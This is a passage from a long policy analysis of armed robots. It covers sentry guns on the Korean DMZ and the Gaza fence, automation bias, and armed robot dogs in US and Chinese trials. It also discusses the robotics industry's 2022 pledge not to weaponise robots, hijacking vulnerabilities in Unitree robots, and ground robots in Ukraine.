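There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. Dallas is a single case, and police there used the robot after hours of talks, which critics can see as impatience and supporters as a last resort. San Francisco's seven deployments without an injury took place under a ban on deadly force, so they cannot show how officers would behave if they were allowed to kill.

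The rules could still make restraint more likely. A department that wanted to keep deadly force as an option could adopt Ronen's rejected amendment with an exception for cases where delay would endanger someone. It could also require commanders to record whose life was in danger, why that person could not move to safety, and what officers had already tried with the robot. The Dallas police may have had good answers to these questions, but the public record contains only part of them.

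## Sentry guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

A sentry gun watches an area and picks out people by itself, so software makes the first selection even if a soldier pulls the trigger. In Dallas, by contrast, the police had chosen their target before they sent in the robot. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found only three models of sentry gun. Samsung's SGR-A1 and DODAAM's Super aEgis II are South Korean. The Israeli company Rafael makes the third, Sentry Tech, which Israel uses along the Gaza fence.

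### The SGR-A1

Samsung Techwin, then Samsung's defence subsidiary, developed the SGR-A1 (also called the SGR-1) with Korea University to take over guard duty along the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the 250-kilometre strip between North and South Korea. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), the SGR-A1 has three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software. It can spot a person about 3.2 kilometres away by day and 1.6 kilometres away at night.

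The sentry gun issues a spoken warning, and its software can recognise someone who drops a weapon and raises both hands. Its light machine gun has a range of 800 metres. Samsung also offered rubber bullets and a device that emits a sickeningly loud tone, according to its sales literature, quoted in IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest*.

On these figures, a person walking towards the gun at night would take nearly ten minutes to get from the limit of its sensors to the limit of its firing range. An operator could study a lone intruder for most of that time. The operator would have less time if hills or trees blocked the sensors' view, or if the intruder ran.

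The South Korean army installed an SGR-A1 at a guard post in June 2010. A defence ministry spokesman said the military had been testing such robots along the border, according to AFP's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010), which gives a price of 400 million won, then about $330,000. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) adds that the gun had a 40-millimetre grenade launcher, and that the army would install the robots at guard posts along the whole border if the trial succeeded.

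SIPRI says no sentry gun was ever placed inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. The ban is weak evidence, since both Koreas kept armed guard posts in the zone for decades. Military Periscope places the gun on the southern side of the DMZ, which could mean just inside the boundary or just outside it. The wider deployment apparently never happened. By 2017 SIPRI listed the SGR-A1 as retired, after experimental use in Afghanistan and Iraq.

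An earlier Korean trial of sensors and armed robots also went badly. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), a commentary and a weaker source, reports that the army halted its plans after a year of tests because the sensors missed refugees and North Korean troops crossing the zone.

### Could it fire without a person?

In 2007 Samsung insisted that a person had to turn a key before pressing the gun's fire button, and in 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Velez-Green records both denials but finds it credible that the gun could select and engage targets with a human on the loop. He cites a university report for the US Navy's research office, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations, but concedes that outsiders cannot be sure.

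Velez-Green also relies on a remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot." He takes "should" to imply that the robot was able to make the decision. This is weak evidence, because an engineer who had deliberately left out an automatic mode could have said the same thing.

Human Rights Watch (2012) called the gun a "precursor" to a fully autonomous weapon and wrote that it fires "if a human grants the command". SIPRI similarly reports that the gun alerts a control room, where at least two people, an operator and a commander, take over.

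The evidence shows that the SGR-A1 finds people by itself and that soldiers fire it remotely. It may also have had an automatic firing mode. Adding one would not have been hard, because the gun already detected and tracked its target and software would only have had to send the firing signal. But there is no public record of an SGR-A1 firing on its own, in a test or an incident.

The operator's instructions may matter more than the missing mode. A 2010 news report, quoted by shikaisi in *South Korea Deploys Killer Robot In DMZ*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, says that if the robot's operator cannot identify a possible intruder by sound or video, the operator "can order it to fire". But under the law of war, if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, soldiers must treat that person as one. Human control gives an unidentified refugee little protection if the operator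 presumes that unidentified people are not civilians.

### The Super aEgis II and its safeguards

DODAAM completed the Super aEgis II in 2010. It normally carries a 12.7-millimetre machine gun, and Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among its features. The same specifications give its detection range for people as 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes it as firing at people up to 3 kilometres away, but that is its daytime detection range. Detecting a human shape at that distance is much easier than seeing whether the person is armed.

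DODAAM originally designed the gun to do everything itself, including questioning and warning the people it detected. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then gave the gun three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then fire it manually. In the second, a human supervises the gun and can intervene. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time.

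DODAAM said that all its customers used the first mode, but the company is the only source for this claim, and a customer could change the mode. The customers reportedly included the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which used the gun to guard air bases and other important sites. StrategyPage (2020) reports that most of the safety features can be modified at a customer's request, and that it is unclear whether the gun has ever shot anyone in automatic mode.

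The password is also a limited safeguard, because it keeps unauthorised people from firing the gun but does not help the operator judge the target.

### What a closed zone settles

Sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. On a street, that would rule out letting them fire automatically. Velez-Green argues that this limitation matters less in the DMZ, because there are no civilians there and anyone within range is presumably a combatant. Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify every human there as an enemy. Velez-Green accepts that the same rule would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross illegally are not military threats.

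Velez-Green's larger argument is that guns that fire unless somebody stops them could help deter North Korea. South Korea's defences are thin for such a long border, and Seoul is only 35 miles away. Several simultaneous attacks could overwhelm operators who have to approve every shot, but these guns could keep up, so North Korea would have less to gain from attacking. He admits that a supervisor would probably stop a gun firing in error only after it had hit its first victims.

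SIPRI reports that lawyers disagree about whether such a mode is lawful. Some consider it necessarily unlawful because the gun cannot identify civilians or weigh proportionality. Others would accept it where it is reasonable to expect no civilians and the circumstances make force proportionate, such as in the DMZ. US policy relaxes its review requirements for some supervised weapons that defend installations, but only if they target equipment rather than people.

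The DMZ is not empty enough to support this argument. South Korean villagers live and farm inside it at Daeseong-dong, and refugees sometimes cross it. Velez-Green himself says only that most refugees take another route.

Not every enemy soldier in the zone is attacking. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the border fences unnoticed, knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks and defected. A sentry gun could have identified him as an enemy soldier from his uniform, but that would not have shown that he meant to defect.

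Software that recognises raised hands would have helped him only if he had known to raise them. A badly wounded soldier, whom the law of war also protects, may be unable to stand or lift both arms. Human Rights Watch published a photograph of the SGR-A1 in a test with a "surrendering" soldier, but a staged surrender in good light shows little about how the gun would perform in fog or darkness, or when someone panics. Soldiers in Ukraine have since surrendered to ground robots, but people were operating those robots.

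### The guns along the Gaza fence

Israel introduced the Sentry Tech gun system, nicknamed Roeh-Yoreh (Hebrew for "sees-fires"), in 2008. The guns stand on towers every few hundred metres along the Gaza fence. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives their calibre as 7.62 millimetres, while PBS's *Failure at the Fence* describes heavier .50-calibre guns. The difference may reflect a later upgrade.

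Soldiers operate the Gaza guns from observation rooms. At the Nahal Oz base, which appears in Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016), each soldier watched three screens with five views on each. When someone from Gaza came too close to the fence, a soldier marked the spot with a red diamond, which set off a siren and sent the location to commanders or to troops in the field. The soldiers also controlled a machine gun on a watch post a couple of miles away.

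The soldiers in these rooms were women, many of them 19 or 20 years old. An operator who identified a suspicious person could shoot if an officer authorised it, according to The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control*. After 7 October 2023, The New Arab's *Inside Israel’s catastrophic intelligence failure* described the towers as "programmed to fire automatically", but SIPRI and a former soldier who monitored the cameras contradict this.

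That soldier, Rotem Horowitz, told PBS that operators had to "firmly see a weapon and a threat" before acting. They usually fired near people first to scare them away from the fence. The full rules of engagement are not public, and it is unclear from her description whether someone who kept walking after a warning shot counted as a threat.

In 2010, The National described a harsher practice. The army enforced an unmarked no-go area extending up to 300 metres into Gaza and was widely criticised for shooting at civilians who entered it. It admitted using the guns to kill at least two Palestinians the previous December. Israeli media put the total at several dozen, but the army refused to give a figure. The rules may have become stricter before Horowitz served, more than ten years later, but nobody outside the army can tell without a list of shootings and the video of each.

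People still entered this border zone although it was officially closed. The soldiers at Nahal Oz could see a tractor and farmers with donkeys. The restrictions cut Gazans off from valuable farmland, so many people had an innocent reason to approach the fence. Being inside the zone was therefore weak evidence that someone was a fighter, and if the police standard applied, it was no evidence of an imminent threat to life.

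### Guardium

Israel also patrolled the fence with Guardium, a driverless armoured vehicle built by a joint venture of Israel Aerospace Industries and Elbit. It could reach 80 kilometres per hour and carried infrared cameras, radar and microphones. Operators could drive it remotely or program its route. The National reports that it could also shoot at targets and that its makers called it the first "robot soldier".

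Guardium's autonomous driving is documented, but there is no clear evidence that it chose targets and fired at them by itself. The joint venture ended in 2016, though the army kept the vehicle in service. A person usually operates the Jaguar, a later armed robot on the Gaza border, by remote control, according to The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?*.

### Ninety minutes of work in an hour

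The safe use of a remotely fired gun depends on how carefully a person checks its alarms, but armies buy these systems partly so they can use fewer people. Suppose one operator supervises 10 machines, each machine raises 6 alarms an hour, and a proper check takes 90 seconds. Checking each hour's 60 alarms would take the operator 90 minutes.

An operator who receives 60 alarms in the first hour can rush through them at 60 seconds each without a break, check 40 properly and leave 20, or rely on the machine's assessment. If the 20 unchecked alarms stay in the queue, a new alarm at the end of that hour will wait half an hour.

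Two operators can handle the alarms, but if the alarms arrive at random, each will still wait about a minute on average before its 90-second check begins. A person walking briskly crosses a 300-metre strip in about three and a half minutes. After the wait and the check, about a minute is left to issue a warning, wait for a response and get an officer's authorisation. If all 10 machines raise an alarm at once, the last check will end after seven and a half minutes.

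Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested it on 80 students in a simulated flight task. All had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that pointed out problems and recommended actions. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the problems it missed, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students with the aid followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

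A border guard who relies on the alarm could overlook an intruder when it fails to sound, or shoot a farmer when it sounds by mistake. The percentages from students in a simulator do not apply at a border, because the students were not trained soldiers and nobody would have died from their mistakes.

Requiring two people, as with the SGR-A1, may not reduce these errors. The same researchers and a fourth colleague found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that two-person crews made them as often as people working alone. Training participants about the bias led them to follow fewer wrong recommendations, but not to miss fewer problems. An officer who sees the same red diamond on the same video as the operator may add little independent judgement.

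Trained crews make such mistakes too. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

### 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October, Hamas and its allies used drones and gunfire to attack the cameras, gun towers and communications sites that connected the Gaza fence to its operators. A rocket barrage covered the attack, and fighters broke through the fence within minutes. The Israeli army later counted 114 breaches and about 5,500 infiltrators, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.

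Video obtained by PBS shows that at least one gun worked, firing at a group of fighters near Kissufim. PBS also verified attacks on at least two of the gun towers but could not tell from the videos how badly they were damaged. Losing the network did more harm than losing any single gun. Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who had run the army's fence administration, told PBS that the area's command system "was built on one control system", and that the attackers had cut it. Helicopter crews then did not know whom to shoot because nobody on the ground could tell them where each side's forces were. The Electronic Intifada (2024), a pro-Palestinian outlet relaying an Israeli newspaper investigation, reports the loss of 40 per cent of the communication sites around Gaza.

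The operators were vulnerable too. The army's inquiry found that the Nahal Oz operations room was visible from Gaza, according to Israel National News. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that a single soldier was on guard at the base that morning. The attackers killed 53 soldiers there and abducted seven of the women who watched the screens, according to JNS's *Internal IDF probe*. Remote control had moved the operators only a short distance from the fence and had concentrated them in a few rooms.

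The guns were one of several failures. Lookouts had reported unusual movements before the attack, but their commanders did not recognise them as preparations. Few soldiers were stationed near the border, and The Times of Israel's *Troops recount rockets forced them to hide, blinding the IDF* blames over-reliance on the remote-controlled fence. Tirza said the fence's builders had expected a few intruders, not an army. More guards and a second, independent network might have slowed the attack but would not have corrected the mistaken belief that Hamas was only training.

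A gun that kept firing when its link failed might not have helped in the disaster. It would have been useless with its sensors destroyed. If it had survived, its task would have been much harder than the one its designers had planned for, because the attackers were taking Israeli hostages back across the same fence. A gun that treated everybody in the zone as an enemy could have killed the hostages.

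Israel has nevertheless kept investing in remote guns. In late 2024 the army planned to install dozens of the Gaza towers at checkpoints and settlement entrances in the occupied West Bank, and production had begun, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*. Palestinians there pass such places on their way to work or school.

The army had already installed a different remote-controlled system above a West Bank refugee camp. It fires tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," a shopkeeper says in the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022).

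## Robot dogs with rifles and the makers' pledge

Four-legged robots, or robot dogs, can carry a gun up a staircase, along a tunnel or across rubble, whereas a sentry gun covers only the ground around its post. Companies built these robots for research, inspection and patrol. Since 2021, soldiers and weapon makers, mainly in the United States and China, have mounted rifles, grenade launchers and rockets on some of them.

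In October 2022 six robotics organisations, including the Chinese company Unitree, pledged not to arm their robots. Chinese state television has since shown a Unitree robot firing an assault rifle.

### How a patrol robot becomes a weapon carrier

Manufacturers sell most robot dogs with room on the back for extra equipment, called a payload, such as a thermal camera, a gas detector or a robotic arm. An open mount makes commercial sense because a maker cannot foresee every customer's needs, but it also lets customers add weapons that the maker never meant the robot to carry.

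Responsibility for one armed robot may therefore be split between the robot's manufacturer, the weapon's manufacturer and the force that combines the two. The American weapon maker SWORD Defense (2021) designed its rifle module to fit aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and fixed positions. Onyx Industries offers its SENTRY turret with a gun or with sensors alone, according to *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators* (Altman and Parken, 2024).

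Some armies buy directly from the manufacturer. The American company Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 quadrupeds, mostly to military and government customers, according to the Reuters investigation *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). Jiren Parikh, then the company's chief executive, told TechCrunch that Ghost sold only to the United States and allied governments, but would not dictate how they used the robots.

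Other robots are sold through distributors. RoboStore became Unitree's main distributor in North America and supplied universities and technology companies, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). Those customers wanted the robots for research, but a buyer can resell a robot to someone who may not know about the maker's conditions.

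A remote operator may choose a quadruped's route and fire its weapon, but the robot has to balance by itself because no operator could place four feet quickly enough. Parikh told The War Zone, in *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*, that Ghost's robots calculate the forces on each leg 2,000 times a second and can climb stairs by feel, with their other sensors off.

### American trials

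SWORD showed its rifle module on a Vision 60 at a US Army trade show in October 2021. The company claimed a range of 1,200 metres for the rifle and said the weapon could not act without a human in the loop. A trained service member had to operate it over an encrypted link. Ghost Robotics also told The War Zone that the operator fully controlled the weapon.

Later turrets automate more of the targeting. By May 2024 the US Marines' special operations command had two robot dogs with SENTRY turrets. Eric Shell of Onyx told Altman and Parken that the turret looks for people, vehicles and drones, locks onto them and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. As in the Korean sentry guns, software picks out the person before the human makes that decision. Shell added that the operator could be anywhere in the world. That would protect the operator but make the decision depend even more on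 the camera and the connection.

Shell also said the robots were already working in tunnels and guarding perimeters. The command replied that it was only evaluating them and was "not fielding this capability at this time".

The US Army told Janes in July 2023 that it was exploring a rifle for the Vision 60 (Roaten, *US Army experimenting with weaponised Q-UGV for infantry*). In September 2024 it tested the robot with a rifle turret in Saudi Arabia. Military.com's *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024) originally described this as a test against drones, but the Army clarified that the gun had fired at several static ground targets. The article calls the turret AI-enabled but doesn't explain whether software or a soldier chose the targets. Hitting a stationary target on a test range is much easier than telling a fighter from a civilian.

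A newer American system, CODiAQ, carries a 40-millimetre grenade launcher or a 12-gauge shotgun. Skyborne Technologies (2025) announced that it has AI target recognition and that one person operates it with a remote control. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reports that it uses a Vision 60, which moves and navigates on its own and can work in "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous" mode. In context, these terms seem to describe how the robot moves, so they do not show that it fires by itself.

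The Pentagon has cleared CODiAQ for evaluation in combat, according to a company announcement in HeliOps. The $6.5 million contract covers 14 robots, 28 weapon payloads, training and two years of maintenance, which comes to about $464,000 per robot. An Army test centre checked the system against safety requirements. The announcement does not mention any test of whether the software can distinguish fighters from civilians. The programme manager planned live-fire training for October 2026, but it is unclear whether the training took place.

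### Dogs, wolves and mastiffs in China

By 1 December 2022, less than two months after the pledge, Michigan Tech (2022) had linked to a Chinese company's video of a drone delivering a robot dog with a machine gun on its back.

In May 2024 the Chinese army used a rifle-carrying version of Unitree's B1 robot dog in an exercise with Cambodia. A soldier told state television that the robot could replace people "in reconnaissance and target strikes", according to Kharon, a firm that researches security and sanctions risks. The following month, Shane (2024) reported in *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* that American lawmakers wanted the military to examine the threat. An army propaganda video in April 2025 showed a smaller Unitree robot, the Go2, running with soldiers and hitting a target with a rifle.

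These videos show that the robots can carry and fire a rifle, but a soldier off camera could have steered them and fired the weapon. Neither Kharon nor Martina reports evidence that the robots chose their own targets.

China South Industries Group, a state-owned arms manufacturer, exhibited what it called robot wolves at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. The name refers to their ability to work as a pack, in which some scout, some carry supplies and others shoot. Each weighs 70 kilograms, and the group can operate within a radius of 2 kilometres for up to three hours, according to Global Times' *China's military robo-wolves unveiled at Airshow China 2024* (2024). The company claims "dynamic autonomous collaboration" among people, vehicles and robots. At the show, the wolves climbed out of their vehicle and followed a commander's instructions.

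An employee of the developer did not make clear who would control the shooting. During a hostage rescue, soldiers would watch a screen "to make sure it only shoots at terrorists", the employee said in Global Times' *China's newly unveiled light arms, robo-wolf brings versatility, tactical power* (2024). This could mean that a soldier approves every shot, or that the robot chooses a target and the soldier stops it if the choice is wrong, which would put the human on the loop. In a room full of hostages, a soldier might have less than a second to stop the robot.

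Robot wolves appeared in a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 and in mock beach landings that October. Liu wrote in *Underwater anti-mine technology and robot dogs take centre stage* that the Chinese army was using robot dogs or wolves widely by April 2026. Martina, however, wrote in August that walking robots were not yet widely deployed on battlefields. Both may be right, since an army at peace can use robots widely in training without sending them into battle.

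In May 2026 "robotic mastiffs" debuted at a military technology exhibition in Beijing. Global Times reports that the smaller Ying'ao can carry machine guns, reconnaissance equipment or a self-destruct charge, while the larger Tie'ao can carry rocket launchers. State television said the Tie'ao could fire across an arc of up to 240 degrees and was capable of "autonomous pursuit".

Autonomous pursuit is harder than autonomous patrol because the software must track a target while both the robot and the target are moving. But pursuit involves only movement, so a robot could follow someone by itself while a soldier controlled its weapon. The claim that the mastiff fires autonomously comes from Song Zhongping, the commentator who later judged that China's humanoid soldier still needed a person to steer it. He told Global Times that the mastiff could "autonomously detect and engage targets", but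 the newspaper does not describe a demonstration.

If a robot carrying an explosive charge could also pursue autonomously, it would be much closer to attacking autonomously, since the only step left would be detonating the charge. State television said the Tie'ao could pursue autonomously and the Ying'ao could carry a charge, but it did not say that either could do both.

### The October 2022 pledge

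The six signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Open Robotics from the United States, ANYbotics from Switzerland, Clearpath Robotics from Canada, and Unitree. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes a year of discussion and names Unitree as a co-author. Much of the concern was about people arming commercial robots themselves. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, cited "makeshift efforts by individuals" to do so, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

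In *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, published by Boston Dynamics, the signatories promise not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for them, and not to support others who do. They also promise to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They ask lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

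Because the pledge covers "general-purpose" robots, a signatory could design a separate robot for military use without breaking the literal promise. The letter also does not forbid selling unarmed robots to armies, which could add weapons later. The signatories say they do not take issue with "existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They may have meant only to avoid condemning ordinary military equipment, but the sentence makes their position on armed government robots less clear.

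The letter does not mention resale. A company that sells through distributors may not know the final customer, and the words "when possible" give it an excuse not to find out. The letter provides for no audits, complaints procedure or penalties. It also does not commit a signatory to stop servicing a robot after a customer mounts a gun on it.

Open Robotics is best known for the Robot Operating System, free software whose licences let people use it for almost any purpose. Even if the organisation refuses to help a weapon maker, it cannot easily stop that maker from using the software.

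Ghost Robotics did not sign, so the pledge never covered the robot most prominent in American trials.

### How the pledge has fared

There is no public evidence that Unitree has mounted a weapon on a robot or sold one directly to the Chinese army. The company says its products are for civilian use and that it does not sell to China's military. Kharon could not establish how the army obtained the robots in its videos. Unitree may therefore have kept its promise not to arm robots itself.

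Unitree's promise to review customers looks weaker. Kharon searched procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and identified at least eight universities with licences for classified defence work that had bought Unitree products. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Unitree had signed the pledge two months earlier. Anyone reviewing the intended use should have asked questions, although an intermediary may have handled the sale, and the records do not show that the university armed the robot.

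In July 2025, a college in Chongqing published an account of a military training exercise with two Unitree robots. One carried a rifle, and the other launched a rocket across an athletics field.

Unitree did not answer questions from Kharon or Reuters. Its silence is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because China introduced rules in March 2025 restricting what people may publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose what it might know. Outsiders therefore have no good way to check the pledge in the most important cases.

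US Marines also armed a Unitree robot in autumn 2023, attaching a rocket launcher to a Go1 so that they could fire it remotely. There is no sign that Unitree supported this, and the company, based in Hangzhou, could have done little to stop it. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing limits the American military's future use of the company's technology, though it is not a sanction.

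None of the armed robots in these accounts came from the other five signatories. The pledge may have helped, but Boston Dynamics already had a policy against weapons in 2021. Its Spot robot also costs about $75,000, more than most amateurs can afford.

### American research in a Chinese robot

Martina reports that Unitree's designs draw on research that the American military paid for. Between 2010 and 2020 the US Army funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories to improve robots. In 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania removed the heavy central gearbox from a quadruped and put motors in its legs, which helped it sense and respond to the ground.

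The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used these ideas in its Mini Cheetah, a robot that could do backflips. Ben Katz, who helped develop it, published a thesis describing its actuators, the units that move the joints. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies online. Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical to the Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter".

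Unitree says it developed its motors and controllers independently, but its founder, Wang Xingxing, acknowledged the MIT laboratory's pioneering work in his 2016 thesis, which also listed defence among the possible applications. Martina found nothing underhanded in Unitree's use of the research, because the American scientists had published it openly. Joao Ramos, another researcher from the MIT laboratory, said that Unitree copied the Mini Cheetah's structure but did its own engineering for mass production.

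Gavin Kenneally, one of the Pennsylvania researchers, commercialised the work through Ghost Robotics. The same Army programme therefore contributed to both Ghost's Vision 60 and Unitree's robots. Unitree has produced far more robots than Ghost, selling over 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025 alone. Its Go2 costs $1,600, about a hundredth of the price of a Vision 60.

In September 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver from rules favouring American products so that it could buy two Go2s. In its records, the Army cited a shortage of American alternatives "of a satisfactory quality". Reuters could not establish whether the Army completed the purchase.

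### When someone else takes control

In March 2025 the hacker group AHA! disclosed a hidden remote-access service in the Unitree Go1. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) says anyone with the right access key could take complete control of an affected robot. The known key no longer works. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) called the vulnerability critical, but AHA! gave it a provisional score of 6.1 out of 10, or medium on the standard scale.

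The Marines had mounted their rocket launcher on the same model about a year and a half earlier. It is not known whether the service was active on their robot, or whether someone controlling the robot could also have fired the launcher.

Researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed another flaw that September. It gave an attacker complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and two of its humanoids, according to IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. An infected robot could then find others nearby and take them over without human help. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautions that real-world spread would depend on how owners set up, update and operate their robots.

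A hacker who takes over a fixed security camera can spy on people or hide a burglary, but the owner can unplug it. With an unarmed robot dog, the hacker could also follow someone or knock them down. If the robot is armed, the hacker may be able to kill from another country, and soldiers or police who approach the robot to switch it off would have to enter its line of fire.

Requiring a person to approve firing offers no protection if the approval comes from a hijacker, even though the robot technically still has a human in the loop. The weapon must therefore verify who is giving the order.

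An attacker may be able to cause a wrongful shooting without controlling the trigger. They could replace the live video with an older recording, leading a legitimate operator to shoot at someone who has since surrendered. They could also move the robot at the wrong moment and send an approved shot into a bystander. A separate, secure connection for the weapon would not prevent either attack if the operator still relied on the robot's camera and legs.

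Flaws that robots share make this worse. Suppose that each of 14 robots has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised by an attacker in a given year. The chance of losing all 14 is negligible. But if they all run the same software and the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding one flaw that works on every robot, the chance of losing all 14 is 1 per cent.

No widely accepted standard certifies that an armed quadruped can resist hijacking, so buyers cannot rely on a certificate. Existing security standards for industrial equipment cover passwords, updates and network design, but not how a weapon should respond when its robot is compromised. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will impose security requirements on most connected products from December 2027, but it exempts products developed exclusively for defence.

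A useful certificate would require independent specialists to attack the robot and weapon together and check whether the weapon became safe once trusted control was lost. The certificate would lapse if a software update or new payload changed the system and it wasn't tested again.

### Contracts, locks, export controls and laws

A manufacturer can ban weapons in its terms of sale and refuse repairs, spare parts and updates to anyone who breaks the ban. This gives it influence over a business or police department that depends on its support. To bind later owners, the contract would have to require each seller to impose the same ban on the next buyer. Such a contract would do little to stop an army that buys through an intermediary, keeps its use of the robots secret and repairs them itself.

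Technical locks could act before a weapon fires, for example by preventing a robot from running with equipment that its maker has not approved. But such a lock would also block harmless research equipment that lacked approval, and the robot might be unable to tell a gun from another payload of similar weight. A remote switch that disables misused robots has a more serious drawback, because an attacker who gains access to it can disable robots too. If the switch also lets the maker steer the robot, it is much like the hidden service in the Go1. A lock that works on the robot itself, with no remote control by the maker, is safer.

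Export controls are poorly suited to the best-documented Chinese cases, because the robots never had to leave China. China's new export licences for some legged robots may slow purchases by foreign armies but will not affect its own army. American controls cannot withdraw research that is already published. They might still restrict some parts, since China relies on foreign suppliers for certain chips and actuators, according to Kharon. Ghost Robotics, in turn, still struggles to avoid relying on Chinese magnets.

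The United States has also restricted imports. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new foreign-made models, citing the danger that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots" (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*, 2026). Owners can still use models that already have approval, and shops can still sell them (Paganini, *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, 2026). Because the rule depends on where a company makes a robot and not on how well the robot resists attack, even a secure foreign model needs an exemption from the Pentagon, while an American model with the same flaw as the Go1 is unaffected.

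The pledge's signatories asked for laws like the state bills in Massachusetts and New York, which would also bind second-hand buyers. For soldiers' use of these robots, conditions on military purchases are more effective. A defence ministry can refuse to pay for an armed quadruped until the supplier has shown who can fire it, what happens when the link fails and how the weapon responds if the robot is hijacked.

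## Armed ground robots in Ukraine

Most of the evidence on how armed ground robots perform in battle comes from Ukraine. Its forces use thousands of ground robots, mainly to carry supplies and wounded soldiers, but some carry machine guns or explosives. Nearly every account of a robot in combat comes from the unit that operated it or the company that built it, and outsiders have been able to check very little.

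### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia had already tried an armed robot, the Uran-9, in the war in Syria. It is a small unmanned tank with a 30-millimetre gun and anti-tank missiles. In April 2018 A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute, described the Syrian trials to a conference in St Petersburg, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*.

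The designers intended operators to control the Uran-9 from several kilometres away, but the American Foreign Policy Council reports that the link worked at only 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings. That would put operators within range of enemy machine guns. Operators lost control of the robot for up to a minute on 17 occasions, and for up to an hour and a half on two more.

The weapons were unreliable too. A translation of the findings on the blog btvtinfo (2019) lists six firing delays, one failure of the main gun and two failures of the thermal sight. The robot also had to stop before firing, because nothing steadied its gun and sights on the move. A failure rate can't be calculated from these counts without the robots' operating hours. But a Russian ministry researcher had little reason to exaggerate the faults, so his account is more credible than most combat reports. Russia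 had nevertheless accepted the Uran-9 into service by January 2019, according to Military Periscope (2019).

### What Ukraine's robots do

Ukrainian companies delivered 2,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy. The robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, according to defence ministry figures in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*.

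Purchases have gone less smoothly. The government planned to contract for 50,000 robots in 2026, but by mid-May its online marketplace had delivered just over 1,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*. That figure excludes robots that units bought directly. Russia has at least 32 models of its own and has used at least 20 in combat, but on a far smaller scale than Ukraine, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026).

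Few of these missions involve a weapon. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion devoted to ground robots, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply runs or evacuations, and 2 per cent are combat. If the same share applied nationally, robots would have carried out about 630 combat missions in October 2026, or 20 a day. The true number could be lower, because this brigade is unusually experienced with armed robots.

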